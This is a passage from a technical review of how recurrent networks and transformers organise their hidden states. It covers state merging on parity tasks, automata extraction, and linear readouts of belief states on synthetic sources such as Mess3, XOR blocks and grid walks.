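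Suppose two strings should both produce the output 1, but the network outputs 1 for the first and 0.4 for the second. Gradient descent can reduce the error by moving the second string's hidden state toward the first string's. The map from hidden states to outputs is continuous, so the second output approaches 1 as the two states get closer. Van Rossem and Saxe argue that merging nearby states is sometimes the fastest way to lower the loss.

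In their model of this process, the two hidden states are vectors that training can move freely, and N continuations follow both strings in the training data. For each continuation, a smooth map turns the hidden state into the network's output after that continuation. If the two states are close, each map is roughly linear, so the two outputs differ by about the distance between the states times a slope.

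If the two strings have the same correct outputs, any difference between the network's outputs for them is an error. Training can remove this error by shrinking the distance between the two states or by flattening the slopes, which measure how much the outputs change with the state. Gradient descent does both at once until either the distance or the slopes reach zero. The states merge if the distance reaches zero, but if the slopes do, the states stay apart and the difference between them doesn't affect the outputs.

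Let d₀ be the initial distance, s₀² the average squared slope at the start, and Δ² the average squared difference between the two strings' correct outputs. The final distance d is then given by

d² = A/2 + √(A²/4 + cΔ²), where A = d₀² − c s₀²

The constant c is N times the learning speed of the states divided by that of the output maps. The states merge completely only if Δ is zero and A is negative. A few made-up cases show how this works, all with s₀² = 1:

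| Case | d₀ | c | Δ² | Final distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same outputs, close at the start | 0.2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Same outputs, far apart at the start | 1.41 | 1 | 0 | 1.00 |
| The same pair with three times as many continuations | 1.41 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Different outputs after every continuation | 0.2 | 1 | 2 | 1.01 |
| Different outputs after 1% of continuations | 0.2 | 1 | 0.02 | 0.14 |

The last row matters for natural text, where two contexts rarely have exactly the same future. Under this formula, two contexts with nearly the same future end up close together without merging, and the distance grows with the difference between their correct outputs. The parity task can't test this, because two strings agree either on every later output or on none.

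For a recurrent network, van Rossem and Saxe turn the requirement that A be negative into a rough condition:

C < N · Gⁿ⁻ᵐ

Here m is the length of the shorter string, n is the length of the shortest continuation, and C is an unknown constant that depends on the architecture. G is the average factor by which one step of the untrained network multiplies the distance between hidden states. If the initial weights are small, G is below 1, so each step shrinks distances on average and longer strings start out closer together.

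Two strings can therefore merge only if they agree on every later output, and merging is more likely with more training data, smaller initial weights and longer strings. For example, if G is 0.5 and N and n stay the same, adding one bit to the shorter string doubles the right-hand side.

### A tree that collapses

To test this, van Rossem and Saxe trained a network with one recurrent layer of 100 units on all bit strings of up to 10 bits. They started from small weights and minimized the mean squared error, with no penalty on large weights. After each pass through the data, they extracted an automaton, counting two hidden states as one if they were less than a hundredth of the states' standard deviation apart.

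At first, the small weights gave the automaton only a few states and random outputs. As the network learned the training data, the automaton grew into a complete tree with a separate state for each string. When the training loss reached zero, states began to merge, until every new bit led to an existing state. The automaton was then finite, and the loss suddenly fell for strings of every length tested, up to 10,000 bits.

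Merging equivalent states can let a network trained on short strings handle much longer ones. If training covers strings of up to ten bits and each string has its own state in a tree, an eleventh bit leads to a state that training never shaped. In a finite automaton whose transitions all lead back to trained states, the network can process the eleventh bit, or the ten-thousandth, in the same way as earlier ones. This requires the merged states to remain stable over thousands of steps, which is not guaranteed. Omlin and Giles (1996), in *Constructing Deterministic Finite-State Automata in Recurrent Neural Networks*, attribute the poor performance of some trained networks on long strings to unstable representations of the automaton's states.

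In the parity experiments, 103,460 pairs of hidden states merged, and the two states in every pair had the same future outputs. About half of all pairs of bit strings have the same parity, so merging states regardless of parity would have produced tens of thousands of pairs with different parities. The average distance between hidden states also never fell during training, so the pairs did not merge just because all the states moved closer together.

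The simple model doesn't explain the initial growth into a tree, because it predicts that equivalent states move steadily closer. Van Rossem and Saxe extended the model to let the two states move at different speeds, so an equivalent pair can drift apart before it merges. The researchers expect the hidden states of longer strings to move faster, because the network applies the same weights more times to compute them. In the trained network, pairs of strings with very different lengths did drift apart more often before merging.

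Many equivalent pairs never merged. Pairs that included a short string stayed apart, as the condition predicts. Some pairs of longer strings also stayed apart, perhaps because the two never came close enough to affect each other. The 2,046 strings of one to ten bits form about 1.05 million pairs with the same parity. If the 103,460 merged pairs come from a single network, about nine in ten equivalent pairs remained separate.

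The final automaton therefore had far more than the two states it needed, until a standard minimisation algorithm reduced it to two. To generalise perfectly, the network must merge enough states to make the automaton finite, but the redundant states that remain do no harm. Full-future merging was very accurate in this experiment but far from complete.

Van Rossem and Saxe also varied the amount of training data and the size of the initial weights. All the networks they compared learned the training data, but some kept a complete tree and performed at chance on strings of 100 bits, while others formed a finite automaton and got them all right. The change between these outcomes was abrupt. Networks with the same near-zero training loss can therefore differ in whether they merge equivalent states. The researchers found similar behaviour with a different activation function and on tasks defined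 by random automata with up to seven states.

### Whether the mechanism applies to language models

The parity network learns from labelled outputs rather than by predicting the next token. If the bits are random, predicting the next one doesn't require tracking parity, and an ideal predictor needs only one state.

Natural text also rarely meets the theory's conditions, which are that both contexts have the same continuations in the training data and that their correct outputs agree. Most long contexts occur only once. For example, "Dickens is the author of" could precede "Hard Times", while "Dickens wrote" could precede "Bleak House". Training on these examples pushes the two hidden states toward different outputs. The contexts agree only on average, over many similar examples, and the theory does not cover that case. Its formula is also for mean squared error, whereas language models are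 trained with cross-entropy.

Transformers pose a further problem because the explanation for long strings relies on a network that returns to the same state and continues from there. Van Rossem and Saxe trained a one-layer transformer to subtract numbers modulo 96, so that problems such as 5 − 3 and 9 − 7 have the same answer. During training, the number of distinct attention patterns rose and then fell, much as the number of states did in the recurrent network. The number of distinct hidden states did not fall this way, and in a second experiment with modular addition it kept rising. Hidden states can remain distinct even if their predictions are almost equal, because confident predictions don't require nearby final states.

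The number of states counted depended heavily on the distance threshold. Van Rossem and Saxe treated two patterns as the same if their distance was below 1.25 times the largest distance at the start of training. With a much larger threshold, they would have counted one state throughout training, and with a much smaller one, every possible state. The experiment gives no support for merging in a transformer's hidden states, but it is only weak evidence against merging.

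### Automata extracted from transformers

In *Extracting Moore Machines from Transformers using Queries and Counterexamples*, Adriaensen and Maene (2024) recovered small Moore machines, which are automata that give an output in each state. They extracted them from one-layer transformers, with vectors of only 16 numbers, that they had trained to output the current state of a known automaton after each symbol.

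Their method learns a machine from the transformer's outputs on chosen strings. At the same time, it divides the space of vectors just before the unembedding into regions, and splits any region containing contexts that the machine must keep apart. It found the exact target machine in all three runs for five of the seven languages, and in two of three runs for the other two.

One of the two was parity, which the transformers had not really learned. On average, they made their first mistake after about 17 symbols, although they had trained on strings of 32. The extraction method mostly compares short strings, which the transformers handled correctly, so it could return the correct two-state machine for a network that fails on longer ones.

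These results are better evidence of separation than of merging. The training labels were the states, so a successful network had to produce different final vectors for contexts in different states. The vectors for contexts in the same state only had to fall in the same region, which could be large. Adriaensen and Maene did not measure distances within regions.

The method in *Automata Extraction from Transformers* (2024) is even less informative about the transformer's own geometry. According to Adriaensen and Maene, it trains a recurrent network to imitate the transformer and then extracts the automaton from that network. Any clusters it finds therefore belong to the recurrent network.

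Adriaensen and Maene's experiments with only valid strings are closer to language modelling, where the training data consist of text that people wrote. In the language whose strings contain only ones, a single zero makes a string invalid, whatever follows. A transformer trained only on valid strings doesn't need to represent this invalid state, and the extracted machines left it out. The transformers treated contexts with different futures alike because no training example penalized this. Training can therefore separate only contexts, or kinds of context, that the data cover.

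### Why falling dimensionality is not evidence of merging

Large language models also go through expansion and then compression during training, which looks much like the tree and its collapse. Li, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training*, using versions of OLMo and Pythia saved at different points in training. For each version, they took the last-layer vectors at the end of thousands of text samples and measured how many dimensions the vectors effectively used.

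Their main measure, RankMe, is based on the share pᵢ of the total variance along each principal direction:

RankMe = exp(−Σ pᵢ log pᵢ)

If the variance is split equally between two directions, RankMe is 2. If one direction has 90% of it, RankMe is 1.38.

The number of effective dimensions fell sharply at the very start of training, then grew two- to threefold, and then fell again. During the growth, the models' predictions came to match the frequencies of short word sequences in the training data. Most of the improvement on a set of trivia questions came during the second fall. The same broad pattern appeared in models of different sizes and at intermediate layers.

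It is tempting to read the compression as contexts with the same future merging. But dimensionality can fall while such contexts move apart. Suppose A and A′ share one future, B and B′ share another, and their vectors are

A = (1, 1), A′ = (−1, 1), B = (1, −1), B′ = (−1, −1)

The variance is equal in both directions, so RankMe is 2. If training multiplies the first coordinate by ten, RankMe falls to 1.06, but the distance between A and A′ grows from 2 to 20. RankMe measures the overall shape of the cloud of vectors and doesn't show which contexts are neighbours. Li and colleagues did not sort the contexts by their futures, so their measurements can't show whether equivalent contexts moved closer together.

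The models also depended less on the directions with the most variance than on the others. In Pythia-1B, removing the top ten directions left accuracy on multiple-choice science questions almost unchanged, at 0.85 compared with 0.84. Keeping only those ten reduced it to 0.23, slightly below the 0.25 expected from guessing. The compressed models still relied on many directions with little variance, and differences along those directions would barely change the distance between whole vectors.

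Li and colleagues reproduced the phases in a small linear model, where the cause of the compression was different from the merging in the parity network. The linear model first learns to separate the common classes, which stand for common tokens, and later the rare ones. Because it has fewer dimensions than classes, it places much of this new information along directions that are already dominant, so the effective dimensionality falls while the model is learning to separate more classes.

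The compression disappeared when all classes were equally common, when the model had enough dimensions for all of them, or when the loss was the mean squared error instead of cross-entropy. The parity network's states merged even though it met all three conditions, with equally common outputs, 100 units for two classes and a mean squared error loss.

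## Belief states read out of small transformers

Extracting an automaton works best when a few states cover every context. With many noisy sources, though, each new token slightly shifts an ideal observer's probabilities, so the belief state can take infinitely many values. Researchers can't count clusters in that case, but they can calculate the belief state after every context and test whether a linear map recovers it from the transformer's hidden states.

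### The Mess3 experiment

Shai and colleagues trained a transformer on the Mess3 process, a source with three generator states and three tokens, A, B and C. At each step, the source stays in its state with probability 0.9 or moves to one of the other two, with probability 0.05 each. It then emits the token that matches its new state with probability 0.85, or one of the other two with probability 0.075 each. The update rule for belief states gives:

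| Context | Belief in the A, B and C states |
|---|---|
| none | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 |
| A | 0.85, 0.08, 0.08 |
| AA | 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 |
| AB | 0.36, 0.59, 0.05 |
| BA | 0.59, 0.36, 0.05 |
| BBA | 0.42, 0.54, 0.04 |

Each belief state is a point in a triangle, where each corner represents certainty that the generator is in a particular state. Reading an A maps the triangle to a smaller, distorted copy shifted toward the A corner, and B and C do the same for their corners. Each further token puts three smaller copies inside every existing copy, so the possible belief states form a fractal.

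The transformer had four layers, a residual stream of 64 numbers and a context window of ten tokens. It saw only tokens and learned only to predict the next one. After training, Shai and colleagues took the last-layer vector a for each context, before the final normalisation, and calculated the correct belief state b. They then looked for the single matrix W and offset c that minimised

Σ ‖b − (Wa + c)‖²

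over all contexts. The fitted points reproduced the fractal in fine detail. The mean squared error was 0.0004, or a typical error of about 0.02 in a triangle with sides 1.41 long. After the final normalisation, the error was 0.0003.

Three controls make it unlikely that this pattern is an artifact of the regression. Maps fitted at earlier points in training gave a blurred shape that gradually sharpened, and the error fell along with the prediction loss. A map fitted to 20% of the data worked about as well on the other 80%. When the researchers shuffled the belief states among the contexts, the best map sent every context to the centre of the triangle. A good fit is also unlikely to arise by chance, because the map has only 195 adjustable numbers and there are 88,572 contexts of one to ten tokens.

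A linear projection of the residual stream into two dimensions produces the fractal with no further processing. The fractal therefore does not come from the way Shai and colleagues plotted the data, a possibility readers raised in response to the forum post that first announced the result.

The fractal is weaker evidence than it seems that the network encodes information about the distant future, because in Mess3 the next-token probabilities determine the belief state. For example, the probability of an A is 0.114 plus 0.659 times the belief in the A state. Any network that predicts the next token well must therefore encode the belief state in its final vector in some form, even if it encodes nothing else about the future.

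Mess3 also has no two contexts with exactly the same future. If the belief state starts at (1, 1, 1) and the denominators are multiplied out at each update, its three numbers stay whole. After every update, the number for the state that matches the latest token is divisible by 17 and the other two are not. The belief state therefore determines the latest token and, because each update can be reversed, all the earlier tokens too. An experiment on Mess3 can therefore test only whether contexts with nearly equal futures are close, not whether contexts with equal futures merge. Many nearly equal pairs share their last few tokens and might be close for that reason alone. A pair like AB and BBA would be more informative, because the two contexts end in different tokens but have similar belief states.

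### Why the linear fit is a finding

Good prediction does not guarantee that a linear map can read out the belief state. The output layer requires the next token's log probabilities to be linear in the normalised state, but in Mess3 the belief state is linear in the probabilities themselves.

The argument about recurrent networks doesn't guarantee linearity either, because it requires only that contexts with different futures get different vectors. Suppose a network stores two coin flips as (0, 0), (0, 1), (1, 0) and (1, 1). The vector determines whether the flips differ, but if we code "differ" as 1 and "same" as 0, the best linear fit gives one half at all four points.

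Rick Goldstein built a transformer by hand that predicts the exclusive-or source perfectly without a linear code for the belief state. Shai and colleagues trained a transformer on the same source, and it did have a linear code, across all its layers taken together. The loss permits both solutions, so we need experiments to find out which one training produces.

### How attention approximates the update

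Each step of an exact belief update needs the result of the previous step, but attention combines all earlier positions at once. Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues studied how a transformer reconciles the two in *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations* (2025). They trained one-layer transformers on many versions of Mess3 and looked at the vectors after attention and after the feed-forward step.

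They propose that attention computes a constrained belief, in which each token contributes separately:

r = π + Σₛ [P(state now | xₛ) − π]

Here π is the belief before any tokens, and P(state now | xₛ) is the belief an observer would have after seeing only the token at position s. The bracketed term is therefore what that token alone adds to the belief.

For Mess3, a token's contribution is multiplied by ζ = 1 − 3x for each position further back, where x is the probability of moving to each of the other states. If x is 0.15, ζ is 0.55. If each state also emits its own token with probability 0.6, an A in the latest position adds (0.27, −0.13, −0.13), and an A one position earlier adds (0.15, −0.07, −0.07).

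| Context | Constrained belief | Exact belief |
|---|---|---|
| AB | 0.35, 0.53, 0.13 | 0.32, 0.51, 0.17 |
| AA | 0.75, 0.13, 0.13 | 0.73, 0.13, 0.13 |
| a long run of A's | 0.93, 0.04, 0.04 | 0.82, 0.09, 0.09 |

The sum overcounts repeated evidence. In the exact update, another A changes the belief little once the observer is fairly sure of the A state, but in the sum each A contributes the same amount.

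An attention head can compute this sum directly. It adds up value vectors vₛ with weights that depend on the current position d and the source position s:

update at d = Σₛ A(d, s) vₛ

In the trained networks, the value vectors pointed in three directions, one for each token, toward the corners of the belief triangle. The attention weights hardly depended on which tokens were present and fell by a factor of about ζ per step, as the theory predicts. The feed-forward step then reshaped the resulting fractal into the exact fractal of belief states.

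The theory also predicts when one head isn't enough. If x is above 1/3, ζ is negative, because the source leaves its state so often that an A one step ago is evidence against the A state now. Attention weights can't be negative, so a single head can't produce the alternating signs. One-head networks did predict worse in this case and had the wrong geometry. Two-head networks could produce the alternating signs because their heads had value vectors that pointed in opposite directions.

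The prediction fit closely when the probability of emitting the matching token was between 0.2 and 0.6, and less well outside this range. The original experiment used 0.85, where the formula can't give valid probabilities. After AA, for example, the belief in the A state would be 1.29. The input vectors at the first two positions also pointed the opposite way from the prediction, which Piotrowski and colleagues could not explain.

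The two stages matter for the conjecture because the distance between two contexts depends on which stage one measures. In the example above, the constrained beliefs for AA and for a long run of A's are about twice as far apart as the exact beliefs.

### Sources with no finite classical generator

Some sources would need infinitely many generator states, but a short vector can summarise their past. The update rule is still η′ = ηT⁽ˣ⁾ / (ηT⁽ˣ⁾**1**), but the entries of η no longer have to be probabilities, and **1** is replaced by whatever vector gives η a total probability of 1. Physicists call such sources quantum if a small quantum system could generate them and post-quantum if no finite quantum system could, though in both cases the data are ordinary sequences of tokens.

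Riechers, Elliott and Shai (2025), in *Neural networks leverage nominally quantum and post-quantum representations*, trained four kinds of network on four sources. The networks were transformers, plain recurrent networks, and two recurrent designs, LSTMs and GRUs, which have gates that control what the state keeps. One source was Mess3. Another, the Bloch Walk, needs only a single quantum bit, and its belief state is a point (u, v) in a disc. With the paper's settings, the next-token probabilities are

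P(0) = 0.25 + 0.069v,  P(1) = 0.25 − 0.069v

P(2) = 0.25 + 0.069u,  P(3) = 0.25 − 0.069u

In every case, a single linear map with an offset recovered the correct vector from the network's activations in all layers, joined together. Maps fitted to untrained networks did much worse. For the Bloch Walk, the error fell by more than 80% in the first 20 to 40 epochs of training. *What Arranges Features in Activation Space*, from ICML 2026, reports the same result for the same four kinds of network on a classical, a quantum and a post-quantum source.

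The FRDN source is a stronger test than Mess3. It has only two tokens, so one number gives the next-token prediction, but its belief state has three independent coordinates. No linear map could compute all three from that number. The networks must therefore make more information about the past linearly available than just the next-token probability.

Riechers and colleagues also tried to read out the belief states of a simpler classical model that remembers only the last three tokens. The fit was much worse, but this doesn't show that the networks discard the exact tokens, as merging would require. Once three tokens are known, that model's belief state for the Bloch Walk is a list of 64 entries, with a 1 for the right triple and 0 elsewhere. A linear map could fail to recover this list even if each token were easy to read out separately, because recognising a triple means combining three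 facts.

### Sources made of independent parts

A full belief state grows exponentially with the number of hidden variables it tracks. Suppose one variable has probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, and a second, independent variable has 0.6 and 0.4. The joint belief lists a probability for each of the four combinations: 0.42, 0.28, 0.18 and 0.12. A network can instead store one number for each variable, 0.7 and 0.6, without losing information.

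In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) tested whether transformers represent one joint belief over several processes or a separate belief about each. They ran three Mess3 processes and two Bloch Walks side by side and gave each combination of outputs its own token, 432 in all. The token labels did not reveal the five parts. A joint belief over all five varies in 3⁵ − 1 = 242 dimensions, whereas five separate beliefs need only 5 × 2 = 10.

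The trained transformers used the compact form. Before training, it took about 100 directions to account for 95% of the variance in the hidden states. After training, it took only 11, whereas a joint representation would have needed 135. The result was similar in a network with a 480-dimensional residual stream, which had ample room for the joint form.

The researchers also varied one part at a time and counted the directions in which the hidden states moved. The five counts added up to 14, and all the variation together spanned 12 directions, so the parts occupied nearly separate, perpendicular subspaces. When subspaces are perpendicular, the squared distance between two contexts is the sum of the squared distances within each subspace, so two contexts that differ in only one part's belief are closer than two that differ by as much in each of the five.

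A further experiment showed that this preference can keep a network from separating contexts with different futures. The researchers gave each token some chance of being replaced with a random one. A replaced token misleads the observer about all five parts at once, so the correct beliefs about the parts become correlated, which five separate beliefs can't express. At every noise level, the transformers' activations still collapsed to about ten dimensions within hundreds of training steps. At higher noise levels, they later expanded into more dimensions. During the ten-dimensional phase, a network can treat two contexts alike because the belief about each part is the same in both, even though different correlations between the parts give the contexts different futures.

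Plain recurrent networks and LSTMs also had far fewer effective dimensions than the joint form requires, though the pattern was less sharp. About 10 directions explained 95% of the variance in a plain recurrent network with 32 units, and about 16 did in one with 64 units.

### What a good fit leaves open

Like any successful linear probe, these fits are evidence that the model separates contexts with different beliefs, but not that it places contexts with nearly equal beliefs close together. The three outputs of the Mess3 map always add up to 1, so the map ignores at least 62 of the residual stream's 64 dimensions. Contexts with nearly equal beliefs could be far apart in those dimensions.

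It therefore matters whether researchers measure distances before or after applying the fitted map. Riechers and colleagues compared the cosine similarity of every pair of belief states with that of the matching pair of hidden states after applying the map, and found R² values of 0.99 to 1.00. If the map's outputs are almost equal to the correct belief states, their cosines must almost match too. The comparison confirms that the fit is good, but it doesn't show that the original hidden states have the same geometry.

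Piotrowski and colleagues' pictures are better evidence on this point because they come from principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which the hidden states vary most and does not use the belief states. The belief fractal appeared in these leading directions, so it is a large part of the geometry rather than a faint pattern that only a regression could find.

A Mess3 belief needs two dimensions. The first two components of the final hidden states covered 98% of the variance for one version of Mess3, but only 77% and 71% for two others. The remaining variance could come from a belief surface that curves through extra dimensions, the position in the sequence, or details of the context that no longer affect what comes next.

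The five-part experiment allows a rough estimate of how far apart contexts with equal beliefs are. If the belief state fully determines a context's position along the 11 main directions, two contexts with equal beliefs can differ only along the other directions, which account for 5% of the variance. Distance grows with the square root of variance, so the two would typically be at most √0.05, or about 22%, as far apart as a random pair, which would be substantial merging.

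The supposition needs its own test because the 11 directions could also carry other information, such as the identity of the latest token. A low count is also partly due to the tokens themselves. The transformer's input vectors stored each token as a combination of its five parts, so they already used only about 12 directions. Kutluozen and colleagues' backward regression, which predicts hidden states from beliefs, would measure how much of the variation in hidden states the beliefs explain. Even a good result would be evidence about next-token merging as much as full-future merging, because in this experiment each part's next output determines the belief about that part.

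Two of the non-classical sources allow a more direct test. In both FRDN and the Moon process, the post-quantum source, the token "a" resets the belief state, so all contexts that end in "a" have exactly the same future. In the Moon process, the matrices for "b" and "c" also give the same result in either order. After an "a", only the numbers of b's and c's matter, so "abc" and "acb" have exactly the same future although they end in different tokens. The low fitting errors imply that the map sends contexts with the same future to nearly the same point. Comparing the distance between these contexts before the map is applied with the distance between random pairs would show whether the network itself places them close together.

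### Equal futures in a network that tracks a hidden cause

*Small Transformers Track Bayesian Evidence for Latent Common Causes* (Mohammadpour and Franke, September 2026) reports measurements of hidden states that bear directly on contexts with equal futures. The study used a source with three families of tokens, each with one parent variable and two child variables. Each variable is either plus or minus. The parent is plus half the time, and each child matches the parent with a probability p of 0.7, 0.8 or 0.9, depending on the family. The source picks a family, writes the three values in random order, adds a separator and starts again.

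A child that comes before its parent is evidence about the parent. Each plus child adds λ = log(p / (1 − p)) to the log-odds that the parent is plus, and each minus child subtracts λ. If p is 0.8, the parent is plus with probability 0.80 after one plus child, 0.94 after two plus children, and 0.50 after one of each.

Mohammadpour and Franke trained 45 tiny transformers, each with 4,051 parameters and hidden states of 16 numbers. For one family, they withheld the parent during training whenever it came after both children, so the networks could learn how to combine two children only from the other families. On the withheld cases, the KL divergence from the exact probabilities was about ten times the overall average, but still far below that of a random baseline. The rule therefore carried over to sequences the networks had never seen, with some loss of accuracy.

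Attention in the networks roughly averaged the two tokens' vectors. One direction of the result encoded the sign of the evidence (plus, minus, or zero if the children disagreed), but not whether one child or two had supplied it. The final normalisation made up for most of this missing information, because the average of two children's vectors is shorter than a single child's vector, and normalisation scales shorter vectors up by more, which increases the log-odds. In the withheld cases, the vectors shrank only 67% as much as in the other families, so the log-odds fell short of 2λ.

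Shai and colleagues had not tested whether their transformer used the belief states that they read out. Mohammadpour and Franke did run such a test, by moving the hidden state along the evidence direction. The predictions for the parent and for the unseen child changed together, close to the relation that Bayes' rule requires:

tanh(child's log-odds / 2) = (2p − 1) · tanh(parent's log-odds / 2)

The averaging also shows which contexts the networks merged. The two tokens had nearly equal weights, so "child 1 plus, child 2 minus" and the same tokens in reverse order produced nearly the same vector. The opposing values also cancelled when child 1 was minus and child 2 was plus. All four contexts have the same future, since only the parent remains and it is equally likely to be plus or minus. These measurements are direct evidence of merging because they don't depend on a map fitted to belief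 states.

Other contexts with the same future stayed apart. Once the parent is known, the first child gives no further information about the second. "Parent plus, child 1 plus" and "parent plus, child 1 minus" therefore have the same future, and the networks' predictions after them differed by no more than their usual error. But an average of two token vectors still changes when one of the tokens changes, and Mohammadpour and Franke found that each token's contribution hardly depended on the other token. Changing child 1 from plus to minus must therefore move the vector about as far when the parent is known as when only child 2 is known. The change is irrelevant in the first case, but in the second, with p at 0.8 and child 2 plus, it lowers the probability of a plus parent from 0.94 to 0.50.

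## Contexts that share the next token but not the later future

We can test the two versions of the conjecture against each other using contexts that have the same next-token probabilities but different later futures. A model would place these contexts together if it merges contexts by next-token probabilities, and apart if it separates them by their full futures. Mess3 can't be used for this test because its next-token probabilities determine the belief state.

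A recurrent network with the lowest possible loss must give such contexts different states. In a transformer, the answer can vary by layer. Monea, Godey and colleagues (2026), in *The State-Prediction Separation Hypothesis*, split the training signal at each position into two parts. For a hidden state hᵢ at position i, with ℓⱼ as the loss at position j, the gradient is

∂L/∂hᵢ = ∂ℓᵢ/∂hᵢ + Σⱼ₍ⱼ﹥ᵢ₎ ∂ℓⱼ/∂hᵢ

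The first term rewards information that helps predict the next token. The second rewards information that later positions can use when they attend to position i. At the last layer, the second term is zero because no later position attends to that vector, so the loss does not reward keeping a distinction there that matters only later.

The last layer of a large language model can barely separate contexts that share the next token but not the later future, because nearly every change to the normalised state changes some token's probability. In a network with only two or four tokens, movement in almost any direction has no effect on the unembedding's output, so the last layer could keep these contexts apart without changing the predictions. If a small network drops the difference there, the cause is training, not the algebra of the output layer.

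### Two coin flips and their exclusive-or

Shai and colleagues tested this on the source that emits two coin flips and then their exclusive-or, over and over. They call it the Random–Random–XOR process. Every block of three tokens has an even number of ones, which sometimes lets an observer work out where the blocks begin. After 0010, for example, neither 001 nor 010 can be a block, because each contains a single 1. The third token must therefore have started a block, and the next token must be 1. Continuing from there gives three contexts with the same next-token probabilities:

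| Context | Where the source is | Next token 0 / 1 | Next two tokens 00 / 01 / 10 / 11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 00101 | about to start a block | 1/2, 1/2 | 1/4, 1/4, 1/4, 1/4 |
| 001010 | first flip was 0 | 1/2, 1/2 | 1/2, 0, 0, 1/2 |
| 001011 | first flip was 1 | 1/2, 1/2 | 0, 1/2, 1/2, 0 |

An observer is certain of the generator state after each of these contexts. The process has five generator states but 36 belief states, because an observer can be uncertain in 31 ways before the block boundaries become clear. Many of the 36 belief states share their next-token probabilities with others.

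Shai and colleagues trained the same kind of four-layer transformer as for Mess3 and again fitted a linear map from hidden states to belief states. For every pair of belief states, they compared the distance between the network's versions of the two beliefs with the distance between the correct beliefs and the distance between the correct next-token probabilities. The network's distances followed the distances between correct beliefs closely (R² = 0.95) and the next-token distances much less closely (R² = 0.31).

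The 0.95 mostly reflects how well the map fits, because the network's distances are computed from the map's output. The more important finding is that such a map exists, since the belief has four independent coordinates here and no linear map could compute it from the next-token prediction alone. The same limit applied to the two-token FRDN source.

However, this result requires the vectors from all layers, joined end to end. The map did not recover the beliefs well from any single layer, including the last.

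Joining layers makes a good fit easier to get. Four layers of 64 numbers give the regression 256 inputs, and the process allows only 1,046 different contexts of one to ten tokens, so even 256 random numbers per context would explain about a quarter of the variance. The actual fit was much closer, and it improved as the prediction loss fell during training, so chance cannot plausibly explain the whole result.

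The spread across layers may have to do with how the process's tokens depend on each other. Any two are independent, and only three together carry information about the blocks. In the one-layer transformers that Piotrowski and colleagues studied, attention added up the information each token gives by itself. In this process, an earlier token by itself gives no information about the current generator state, so a single round of that kind of attention can't find the blocks, and the network has to combine tokens in several steps.

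The joined vector also gives the regression access to each layer's update, since subtracting one layer's vector from the next leaves what the later layer added. If one layer encodes part of the belief and a later layer overwrites it, the joined vector still contains it.

So the network separates contexts that share the next token but not the later future somewhere in its layers. The experiment doesn't show that the geometry of any single layer's hidden state reflects the full future, but it doesn't rule this out either, because one layer could hold all the distinctions in a curved arrangement that no linear map can read.

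### Random walks with obstacles

*Predictive Statistics Shape Emergent World Representations of Grid Walkers* (2026) trained networks on a source for which one layer does show the geometry. A walker starts at the centre of a square grid, moves left, right, up or down 20 times, and must finish at a fixed endpoint. All such routes are equally likely. The networks read up to eight moves and learned to predict each next one.

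The future depends only on the walker's position (x, y) and the number of moves so far, t. If the walker must return to the start and has τ moves left, then

P(right) = ¼ (1 − (x + y)/τ) (1 − (x − y)/τ)

After eight moves, a walker at (2, 0) has 12 moves left. It moves right with probability 0.17 and left with probability 0.34, because more of the routes home begin with a move left. A walker at its starting point makes each move with probability 1/4 at any time, so the next-move probabilities don't reveal how many moves remain.

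For a stronger test, the researchers put obstacles at (1, 0), (−1, 0), (3, 0) and (−3, 0). A walker at (0, 0), (2, 0) or (−2, 0) has obstacles on its left and right, so it must go up or down, with equal chances. The routes "up, down, up, down" and "up, right, right, down" lead to (0, 0) and (2, 0), so they have the same next-move distribution. But if both walkers then move up, the one from (2, 0) is more likely to go left than right, while the one from (0, 0) is equally likely to go left or right.

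The study covered three versions of the walk: a return to the start, a walk to one of two endpoints, and a return to the start around the obstacles. It trained 12 transformers with one or two layers on each version, and all 36 came within 0.02% of the lowest possible loss. It then trained linear probes to recover x/t, y/t and log t from the hidden states. Together these determine the position and the time, and so the entire future. The table gives the range of R² across the 12 transformers, for combinations of position and time left out of the probes' training.

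| Walk | After attention | After the feed-forward step |
|---|---|---|
| Return to the start | 0.93–0.99 | 0.71–0.86 |
| One of two endpoints | 0.96–0.99 | 0.64–0.81 |
| Return around obstacles | 0.84–0.97 | 0.08–0.75 |

After attention, the networks represent the information needed to predict the full future, even in the version with obstacles. In that version, the next move is the same at (0, 0), (2, 0) and (−2, 0), but the three coordinates separate these positions and still explain the vectors well. The study doesn't report the distances between these three positions alone, so the evidence comes from the fit over all positions.

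The feed-forward step then moves the vectors toward the next-move prediction. Comparisons between networks trained on different versions of the walk also show this. After attention, the networks had nearly the same map of the grid, and the feed-forward step then changed it to fit each version's next moves. Centred kernel alignment, a standard similarity score, is 1 if two sets of vectors have the same shape apart from rotation and overall scale. It was 0.95 to 0.97 between most versions after attention. For the plain return and the one-layer networks with obstacles, it was 0.82 after attention and 0.43 after the feed-forward step.

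Attention builds the map by giving almost equal weight to every move so far and averaging their vectors. The vectors for left and right point in opposite directions, as do those for up and down, so the average is proportional to x/t and y/t. The order of the moves doesn't affect the average, so "up, right" and "right, up" give the same result. So do "right, left, up, up" and "up, up, up, down", which both end two squares above the start. This full-future merging follows from how attention works, so showing it doesn't require a probe.

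The merging may be less complete in the residual stream, which adds the attention output to the latest move's input vector, so routes that end in different moves can still differ there. Most of the study's measurements can't detect this because they average the vectors of all routes to the same position before comparing positions.

The one-layer transformers also cast doubt on the usual explanation for separation. In these networks, no later token position uses the vector that attention produces, so the second term of the gradient is zero for that vector and the loss does not train it to hold information for later. The vector still separates grid positions that share a next move. This is probably because the network needs the grid position to predict the next move at most places on the grid, and averaging is a simple way to compute it. The same computation also separates positions where the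 next move is the same. A network trained on a different source, where the next-token prediction is easier to compute than the full state, might not make these extra distinctions.

The researchers also trained 60 recurrent networks, half of them LSTMs and half GRUs. Apart from some of the smallest, these networks predicted about as well as the transformers. Probes could read both the position and the next-move prediction from their hidden states. But a regression in the other direction, predicting the hidden states from position and time, explained only 48 to 79% of the variation in the recurrent networks, compared with 86 to 99% in the transformers after attention. For the walk with obstacles, the next-move prediction explained just 13% of the variation in the top recurrent layer.

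A recurrent network uses its state for every later prediction, so the state's geometry can't reflect only the next move, as the geometry of a transformer's last layer can. *Predictive Statistics Shape Emergent World Representations of Grid Walkers* concludes that the clean separation between a map and a prediction depends on the architecture, since networks without this separation solve the task equally well.

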